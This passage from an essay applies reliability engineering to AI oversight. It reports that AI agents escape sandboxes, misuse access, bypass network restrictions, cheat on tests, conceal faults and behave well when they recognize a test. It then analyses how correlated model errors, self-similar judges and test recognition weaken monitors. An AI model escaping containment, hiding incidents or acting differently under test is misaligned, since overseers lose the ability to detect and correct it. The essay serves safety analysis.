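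Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. But in a later NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, so anyone who assumes it for those systems is relying on judgement.

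The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be its cost. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. These versions will fail more independently than the students' programs only if the models' mistakes overlap less than the students' did.

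### Language models that make the same mistakes

Dietterich's advice, drawn from high-reliability organizations, included building AI systems from several diverse models, so that a critical error in one need not be fatal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how diverse the available models are. They took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

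When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

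Random guessing is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably agree more often than chance too. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so the 60% is not a value for β. It still matters to a company that uses one model to check another, because a checker that would have made the same mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found this when they used models as judges. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company.

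Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Take two models that are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88% of the questions, κ is about 0.36. A value of zero means that they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of only its final choice.)

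Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after correcting for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Meta model 67%, although the Meta model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations and that multiple-choice questions differ from how people use the models.

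A more recent test suggests that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the vote included weaker models and nobody knows for certain which model is best until the answers are marked. Still, at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, and the vote was wrong on many of these.

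### When the system can look for the shared weakness

Neither the students' programs nor the volcanic ash had a goal that a joint failure would serve. Engineers usually estimate β from records of ordinary failures, and these records, like the insurer's error rates, are a poor guide when an AI agent is searching for gaps. If the agent finds an action that all three of the tank's safeguards miss, it can repeat the action, and the safeguards will fail together every time, whether β was previously 10% or 0.1%. The earlier value affects only how long the agent has to search.

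The independence assumption is weakest when the checker is a copy of the system it checks. Suppose the hospital whose agent writes software for drug pumps has a second copy of the agent review the code. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the copy often won't repeat a slip that occurs in one run out of 20, and it may well catch it. But the copy will share any systematic misunderstanding of the dosing rules. And if training has taught the agent to favor a clean test report over working code, the reviewer will favor it too. Giving the reviewer information that the writer didn't have, such as results from a real pump, makes the two less alike, but it doesn't change the preferences they learned in training.

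### The Byzantine generals

Reliability engineers have a theory for parts that behave in the worst possible way. In 1982, the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease considered how a group of computers can agree if some of them may send any message, including different messages to different recipients. They described the computers as Byzantine generals who surround a city and must decide together whether to attack, although some are traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if their commander is loyal, they must follow his.

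Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if one is a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant A to attack, and lieutenant B tells A that his own order was to retreat. A cannot tell whether B is lying or the commander gave two different orders. If A always obeys the commander, he acts correctly when B is the traitor. But B must follow the same rule, so a treacherous commander can make A attack while B retreats.

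A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has the commander's real order and the other's honest report of it, which outnumber the lie. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are loyal and report their orders honestly, so they all see the same three orders and reach the same decision. Tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven. If the generals sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, a lieutenant cannot misreport the commander's order, and the group can cope with any number of traitors.

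Accident-based engineering can apply to hostile parts as well as broken ones, because the proof for the Byzantine generals problem doesn't depend on why a part misbehaves. But it does depend on a limit to how many parts misbehave, and copies of the same part can fail together and exceed that limit. Suppose a system of seven computers can tolerate two that misbehave, and three of them run the same AI model. A single fault in that model can make all three misbehave at once. If all seven run it, the same fault may affect every computer. Signatures don't help with this, because they prove who sent a message but not whether the message is sensible.

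### More guards and less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's three reasons. Each new guard might be working for the terrorists. Guards may also make less effort when they expect someone else to act, as bystanders often do in an emergency. And managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work.

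A simple aircraft example from Downer shows how extra parts can do harm. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Barring an explosion, the aircraft can fly on a single engine. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8%. With four, losing all the engines becomes very unlikely, but more engines can explode, so the chance of losing the aircraft rises to 3.9%.

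How far this applies to guards depends on how much each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that nobody had published data on the size of Sagan's effects. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. When Bunn instead had each additional guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its previous level, the collapse disappeared. With a 5% reduction, the force quickly became almost perfect. He considers this kind of model more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people running them evidently don't think those guards are useless.

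Ghaffarzadegan simulated the three effects and found that slack guards alone wasted effort but didn't reduce security. Infiltrators did reduce it, because managers responded to each fall in security by hiring more guards than they could supervise. The simulation also uses assumed numbers, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

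Bunn also notes that a larger force makes it possible to require two people for any critical task. Suppose each of ten guards has a 1% chance of being an insider, independently of the others. If any guard can open the vault alone, the chance that insiders can open it is 9.6%. If opening it takes two guards, the chance falls to 0.4%. If the guards are replaced with ten copies of one AI model, the two-person rule makes no difference. The chance is 1% with or without it, because either all the copies are insiders or none are.

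People who work alongside AI checkers may feel less responsible for catching errors themselves. In the earlier example, an inspector misses 20% of hazards and an AI checker misses 40%, so together they miss 8% if their errors are independent. If the inspector relaxes because of the checker and starts to miss 50%, the pair misses 20%, the same as the inspector alone used to miss. It would take that large a loss of attention to cancel the checker's benefit, so a mediocre checker can still be worth having even if it makes people somewhat careless.

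### The case for diverse layers

None of this justifies having only one safeguard. Downer doubts the calculations but accepts that redundant parts with different designs are safer than identical ones, although less safe than independent parts would be. Some designers go further and give each part a different kind of input. Aircraft, for example, can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. The hospital could combine an AI reviewer with a pharmacist and a mechanical limit on how much a pump can deliver. A persuasive but wrong explanation might convince the reviewer, and perhaps the pharmacist, but it would not change the mechanical limit.

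Diverse layers also make a search more expensive. Suppose an agent wants one of Knight and Leveson's programs to fail and tries inputs at random. At the average failure rate, it needs about 1,400 attempts. To make two programs fail together it needs about 77,000, even though their failures are correlated. (If they were independent, it would need about 2.7 million.)

The agent would also attract attention. On average, one program failed without the other about 100 times for every test on which both failed, and engineers can build systems to respond to such disagreements. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the aircraft disconnected them if their outputs differed too much for too long. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed, so an agent that searched by trial and error would repeatedly stop the trains.

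This protection is weaker if the agent can practise on its own copy of the safeguards, where nobody sees the disagreements, or knows enough about the safeguards to skip most of the attempts. It also depends heavily on which safeguards the engineers combine. Adding the Virginia program that failed on 94 of the same tests to the Irvine program that failed 97 times would have given almost no extra protection, even though different people wrote them. Engineers can find such pairs by running the safeguards on the same difficult cases and recording what they miss together. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar for software, since hardware designers already search for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them.

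## Near misses, precursor events and incident pyramids

Engineers can also find weak safeguards by studying events in which most safeguards failed and luck or the last safeguard prevented an accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by a water-level reading, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and after about 20 minutes an operator noticed the leak and closed a backup valve. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, warned colleagues that another plant might be less fortunate. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions when, 18 months after the Davis-Besse event, the same two things went wrong in the accident at Three Mile Island, where it had also supplied the reactor.

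A precursor is a minor event that shares part of its causal path with a major accident. The 1977 event was an almost perfect example. Searching for precursors makes sense only if visible small failures precede large ones. Safety managers have often relied on a stronger version of this assumption, which they draw as a pyramid.

### Two claims in one pyramid

Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, published the original pyramid in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. He classed roughly any injury that led to an insurance report as major, so the top of his pyramid is not a count of deaths.

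In 1969 Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury, he found 10 minor injuries and 30 accidents that only damaged property. He also estimated that there were 600 incidents with no visible harm for each serious injury. People seldom report such incidents, so he based this estimate on about 4,000 hours of interviews with workers.

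The pyramid combines two claims. The first is that the ratio of minor to major accidents is stable, which would let a company predict major accidents by counting minor ones. The second is that minor and major accidents share causes, so fixing the causes of minor accidents also prevents major ones. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a loose handrail may cause both bruises and deaths, but the number of bruises per death depends on how high the stairs are.

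The claim about the ratio has held up badly. Heinrich reported 29 minor injuries for each major one and Bird reported 10, though they defined the categories differently. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of recorded non-fatal injuries in private industry fell by about two thirds between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, while the rate of fatal injuries fell by only about a third. Some of the gap may come from employers who stopped recording minor injuries, but such under-recording is also a reason not to predict deaths from minor injury counts.

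The claim that near misses and accidents share causes has held up better than the claim about their ratio. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested it on British railway incidents in *Accident Versus Near Miss Causation* (2004). They sorted the causes into 21 types and compared how often each type occurred in near misses, in incidents that caused damage, and in incidents that caused injury or death. Only three types differed significantly, and about one would be expected to differ by chance at the usual 5% level. Wright and van der Schaaf regarded this as qualified support, which seems right, because a modest sample can miss real differences. They also pointed out that earlier researchers had often tested the ratio when they believed they were testing for shared causes.

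### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a tall tower that separates hydrocarbons. They pumped liquid in for hours while almost none flowed out. An instrument showed a level of about eight feet when the real level was around 158 feet, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack and shot out of the top. Vapour from the liquid exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

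The refinery's injury rate had been improving. In 2007, an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken better injury figures for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. A refinery can reduce these with gloves and handrails, which don't control the liquid level in a tower.

The Texas City explosion did have precursors. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, and that the tower had overfilled during most of its recent start-ups. The refinery did not investigate these events. Heinrich had written about accidents that were similar to each other, so he was not really to blame when managers treated minor injuries, such as sprained ankles, as the same kind of event as an explosion.

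### How close an event came to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. Its analysts don't count events by the harm they did. They take what went wrong as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage, which means that the nuclear fuel overheats badly:

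P(core damage | what actually happened).

If a fault has lasted for some time, such as a pump broken for six weeks, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage during that time. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

In 2001 the NRC asked operators to inspect the lids of certain reactors for cracks. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, persuaded the NRC to let the plant keep running until February 2002. The inspection then revealed a hole about the size of an American football in the lid. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was still holding back the water in the reactor.

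Nobody was hurt, so on Bird's pyramid the hole would be one of 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury. The NRC's analysts calculated that the plant's condition had raised the probability of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. In simplified form, the calculation multiplies two probabilities:

P(the reactor loses its water) × P(emergency cooling then fails).

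If the chance of losing the water were 20% and the chance that the cooling then failed were 3%, the chance of both would be 0.6%. These two input figures are invented, and the real analysis considered leaks of several sizes. The analysts could not use the emergency pumps' normal failure rate because debris might have blocked the pumps.

Davis-Besse also shows how concealment affects such a system. FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and it agreed to pay $28 million. But the employees could not control all of the leak's effects. Rust particles had been clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, and staff were eventually changing the filters about every other day. An inspector who asked about them could have learned something the company had left out of its letters.

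### Three ways an optimizing system breaks the inference

An AI agent may cross boundaries harmlessly many times for each time it causes serious harm. Developers would like to use the harmless cases to estimate how often serious ones will happen, but the ratio can change whenever they replace the model.

Some evidence comes from Siren, a test Anthropic published in November 2026 that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 scenarios, four recent models looked outside or tried to in 21 to 32% of cases, and misused what was there in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed in 0.6 to 1.6%. That is at least 13 cases of looking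 outside, or trying to, for each misuse.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, misused what it found in 25.8% of the scenarios, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Even if it reached outside in every scenario, its ratio of reaching outside to misuse was at most four to one. Using that ratio to predict the newer models' misuse would have given an answer wrong by a factor of more than three.

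In this case, the error would have been on the pessimistic side. The fall is hard to interpret, though, because the newer models also said more often that they suspected a test, and Anthropic can't say whether that made them more careful. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also expect more capable models to find more ways out and be able to do more serious things once outside. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies among the limitations of its analysis.

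The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the absence of a disaster is only modest evidence of safety when capability keeps rising. Suppose the chance of a major accident is 1% in one quarter and doubles in each of the next three. The chance of a completely quiet year is then

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 ≈ 86%.

A company would therefore probably see no accident all year, and then start the next quarter with a risk of 16%.

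Repairs can also make the ratio unreliable. For example, a coding agent might produce 300 visible minor failures for each serious hidden one. If its developers train away 90% of the visible failures without affecting the hidden one, they will see only 30. At the old ratio they would expect 0.1 serious failures, but there is still one, so they would underestimate the number of serious failures tenfold. The repairs would still be worth making, but the drop in visible failures would overstate how much the agent had improved.

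The opposite can also happen. In Anthropic's experiment with programming tests, giving the model permission to cheat improved the rest of its behaviour. A developer who counted only the cheating would have missed this.

A system that hides its faults may produce no visible precursors. An agent whose score falls after every recorded incident benefits when incidents go unrecorded, whereas the pumps at Davis-Besse did not adjust their behaviour to the NRC's threshold.

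### What a quiet quarter is worth

A small calculation can show how reassuring a quiet period should be. Suppose that before releasing an agent, its developers think there is an 80% chance that it is safe, a 15% chance that it is openly faulty, and a 5% chance that it is faulty but hides its faults. They expect an average of three visible events a quarter if it is openly faulty, and none if it is safe or hides its faults perfectly.

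The quarter passes without an event. If events occur independently at a steady rate, an openly faulty agent has a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, of producing none. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is concealing a fault is now

0.05 / (0.80 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 5.8%.

| | At release | After one quiet quarter | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Openly faulty | 15% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
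| Faulty and concealing | 5% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

After the quiet quarter, the chance of any fault has dropped from 20% to 6.7%. Concealed faults account for almost nine tenths of the remaining risk, and more quiet quarters won't reduce the risk from them. On these assumptions, that risk settles just below 5.9%.

The rise from 5% to 5.8% is small, so silence alone is only weak evidence that an agent is concealing faults. It is stronger evidence when the developers expected reports of problems. If they had started with a 20% chance that the agent was safe, 60% that it was openly faulty and 20% that it was concealing faults, the same quiet quarter would raise the probability of concealment to 47%. This case is closer to METR's worry about a sudden fall in misbehaviour. When a model has cheated as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, a clean record in its successor needs some explanation, such as a known change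 in training.

### Imperfect concealment and early warnings

Perfect concealment is a strong assumption, because an agent would have to know everything its developers record and anything they might later think to check. FirstEnergy's employees understood their plant well and still left evidence in the filters, which had collected rust.

Suppose instead that a concealing agent leaves a noticeable trace once every two quarters on average. The chance that it is concealing a fault falls from 5% to 3.6% after one quiet quarter and to 0.8% after a year. Waiting therefore helps if concealment is imperfect, someone is looking for the traces, and the agent stays the same. But AI developers seldom wait that long before releasing a new model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The old model's record still has some value, since the developers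 may have trained both models in similar ways, and Anthropic's risk report uses experience with earlier models as one of its arguments. However, the developers have to show that this experience carries over to the new model.

There is also plenty of evidence that loophole-seeking gives early warning. The boat in OpenAI's racing game was circling its lagoon in 2016, long before anyone gave AI agents access to important computer systems. METR saw o3 cheat a year before it tested Sol. Anthropic's experiment suggests that cheating on tests and sabotaging safety work can have a common cause, so the cheating may warn of the sabotage. In this respect, AI developers are in a better position than the managers at Texas City, because the minor events they observe are often the kind that warn of serious ones.

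Anthropic has acted on such warnings at least once. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 changed the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still low for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. This is how a precursor programme should work, but ratings such as "low" don't show whether the estimate rose by a tenth or tenfold.

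Developers can also ask an agent to report weaknesses, as airlines ask pilots to report near misses. In Siren, giving the models a tool for reporting faults in the sandbox reduced attempts to reach outside by 7 to 33 percentage points, according to Infobae. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that in a separate test Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that every attempt was of low severity and that the model had reported them all. This is reassuring to the extent that the testers could have detected unreported attempts.

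### Tens of thousands of incidents

News reports in October 2026 suggested that incidents were common. For instance, in an article about David Robinson's resignation, Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that Opus 5.5 had tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. The article also included Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants.

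The first figure comes from Madison Mills's Axios article of 26 September, *Scoop* (2026). Mills relied on unnamed sources, so it is not an official count. They told her that the incidents included both failed and successful attempts, and that some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most were not known to have caused any real-world harm. Her sources also said that the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

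Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI had informed more than a hundred organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The count may well grow, since the company was still reviewing around 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months.

Mills cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 as the source of the 1.5%. She adds, as Asianet Newsable did not, that these were adversarial experiments with tasks that no model could solve without escaping. The figure therefore describes how often the model tried to escape when the only alternative was to fail, not how often it does so in ordinary jobs. Opus 5.5 was also one of the four recent models in Siren, all of which looked outside or tried to in at least 21% of the scenarios. Neither number is a general escape rate for Opus 5.5, because the two tests differ in their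 tasks and in what they count.

A count of incidents is not very informative without the number of runs. Mills reports that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 20,000 incidents, one run in ten went wrong if the total was 200,000 runs, but only about one in 24,000 if it was 481 million.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. It found three such incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. This scan missed some transcripts that turned out to include a fourth incident, so the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no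 others of similar or worse severity.

All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built and that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Most of the 481 million runs offered no comparable opportunity, so the relevant denominator is the number of runs with that kind of access, which must be far smaller. The search also used a Claude model to look for misbehaviour by Claude models, so the reviewing model may share some of their blind spots.

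Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to circumvent restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during use inside the company, about the same rate as Mythos 5. A completion is a single response from the model, so the rate per job could be much higher. If an agent produces 200 responses in a job, a rate of 0.01% per response could mean an attempt in as many as 2% of jobs. Mythos 5 also misused what it found in 25.8% of Siren's scenarios. This is consistent with its low rate inside the company, because Siren's scenarios are full of deliberate temptations and most office work isn't. Siren's rate therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work, just as a test of pumps with deliberately loosened bolts shouldn't be used to estimate how often pumps fail in normal service.

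### A precursor measure for AI agents

An AI developer who wanted something like the NRC's programme would start by recording the number of runs and how many of them gave the agent an opportunity for the behaviour being tracked. For each event, the record should include the model's version, instructions and permissions. It should separate attempts from successes, and deliberate tests from ordinary work. Otherwise, a company that tests its models more heavily will appear to have more dangerous models.

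The record also needs to include how the event was discovered. An incident the agent reported is different from one a monitor detected, and both are very different from one an outside organization had to point out. If outsiders find a growing share of the incidents, the company's count is becoming less reliable, even if that count is falling. Any attempt by the agent to hide what it did deserves its own entry, however trivial the action, because it makes every clean record from the same model less trustworthy.

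Finally, the record should list which safeguards worked. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model bypassed its network restrictions during training. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A count of incidents would include this as one among tens of thousands, without recording which safeguards worked or that stopping the run depended on the engineers.

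The next step in the NRC's method would be to estimate how likely serious harm was, given that the automatic stop had failed. Suppose that engineers fail to stop a run in time 5% of the time, and that a run nobody stops has a 2% chance of doing serious harm. The probability of serious harm is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%. If an automatic stop normally fails one time in a hundred, its failure here made serious harm a hundred times as likely. These numbers are invented, and a developer would struggle to justify real ones, but even rough estimates would help show which of the incidents to investigate first.

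Analysts estimate the failure rates of a nuclear plant's remaining safeguards largely from records of ordinary operation, but for an AI agent they should use trials in which the agent has a reason to defeat those safeguards. The 5% in the example applies only if the engineers receive an alert. If the agent could suppress the alert, the engineers wouldn't know to stop the run, and the chance of serious harm would be 2% instead of 0.1%.

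## Testing and monitoring a system that can hide its faults

Trials are a guide to an agent's later work only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Engineers who test valves can mostly assume this. Their difficulty is the number of trials required, which can be enormous even for a machine that doesn't hide its faults.

### What a clean record proves

The 3/N limit on the insurer's draft claims comes from a short calculation that applies to other clean records too. Suppose a lift maker tests an emergency brake N times and it never fails. If the brake fails with probability p at each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. The maker can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

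(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N.

So 3,000 clean tests support the claim that the brake fails less than once in 1,000 uses. By the same rule, showing that a part meets the airliner standard of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. The standard isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it still leaves a chance of about one in ten that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one such failure in 30 years.

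Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean run says about the next one. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. It has an even chance of surviving a billion more hours only if it has already run for a billion without failing. People with good reasons to trust the program can start from a more favourable position, but nearly all their confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

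A developer's past successes add less confidence in its next product than one might hope. If a method has produced n good products out of n, and nobody knew anything about the method at the start, the chance that the next product is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that has made nine sound models should therefore allow a 9% chance that the tenth is not sound. Littlewood and Strigini think this estimate is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. Similarly, a repair may introduce a new fault, and apparently the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the program again for a long time. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour in many places at once, so clean tests from before retraining should count for less.

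Computers have since made it much easier to run very long simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides if each result was right. The oracle at the imaginary hospital was the faulty scoring program, which would have passed any further tests that crashed.

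All these calculations require tests that represent the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers cannot test a program in one environment and use the results to predict how reliable it will be in another. They were describing unintended differences, such as an operating system that crashes more often at one site than at another.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

In the usual American emissions test, a car stands on rollers and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds for about 31 minutes, covering 11 miles. The pattern is public so that any independent laboratory can repeat the test.

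The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on real roads. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. The team put a portable exhaust analyser in three cars and drove five routes in California, including a motorway, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. California's air regulator tested two of the cars on rollers.

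| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes | On the rollers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | Not tested |

The team considered ordinary explanations for the difference. They had checked each car's diagnostic computer before the tests, and it reported no faults. Cold engines normally pollute more, but they could not explain the difference because the laboratory test includes a cold start and the road tests started with warm engines. Car A emitted significantly more nitrogen oxides while it was burning soot out of its filter, though the team could only speculate about the cause. They also warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Car B met the limit on flat stretches of the long drive with cruise control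 on, so a short road test under those conditions might have cleared it.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had cheating software. These cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes.

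According to *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, the software compared the distance driven and the time since the engine started with stored curves for the official tests. If the journey didn't match any of the curves, the software turned down some of the emissions controls. Volkswagen had a reason to turn them down. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the soot filter would otherwise have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal driving, while the rules required 120,000.

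They found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X, which used a timer. Because emissions tests are short, a car can keep its emissions low for about as long as a test lasts and pollute afterwards, without having to detect the test.

Later versions of Volkswagen's software were more selective about what they treated as a test. Contag and colleagues found four versions from December 2014 that also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. California was already investigating by then. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) reports that prosecutors alleged Volkswagen had presented a 2014 software update as a repair, when its purpose was to detect tests more accurately.

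Ten thousand clean laboratory tests would have let the regulators conclude, by the 3/N rule, that these cars broke the limit in less than 0.03% of cases. That figure would have held only for tests on rollers, because the cars broke the limit far more often on the road. Some people wrote the software to deceive the regulators and others approved it, so the authorities could prosecute a company. Developers who find similar behaviour in an AI model may have to explain it even though none of them wanted it.

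### A system that recognizes some of its tests

Volkswagen's software recognized the official test very reliably. Suppose instead that an AI agent misbehaves in a share f of its real jobs, and would misbehave equally often in tests, except that it recognizes a share s of them and then behaves properly. Testers see misbehaviour at the rate (1 − s)f, so N clean tests show only that

f < 3 / (N(1 − s)).

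| Share of tests the agent recognizes (s) | What 3,000 clean tests show about real jobs |
|---|---|
| 0% | Fewer than 0.1% go wrong |
| 20% | Fewer than 0.125% |
| 90% | Fewer than 1% |
| 99% | Fewer than 10% |
| 100% | Nothing |

An agent that recognizes one test in five weakens the evidence only a little, and testers can make up for it by running 25% more tests. Near the bottom of the table, a small improvement in recognition makes a large difference. Testers don't know s, and its average over a set of tests could mislead them. A routine programming task looks like ordinary work, but a task that leaves a password exposed may look like a trap, and that task probably matters more for safety.

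### Ken Thompson's compiler

Reading a system's code can also fail to expose hidden faults, so having somebody read Volkswagen's code might not have been enough. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how this can happen in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. His example was a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into the machine code that computers run.

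1. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password. The login program's source code looked innocent, but anyone who read the compiler's source code could see the trick.
2. He added a second alteration, which recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once and then deleted both alterations from the source code.

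After that, anyone who used the existing compiler to build a new one from the clean source code got another altered compiler. They could read every line of source code for both programs and find nothing wrong.

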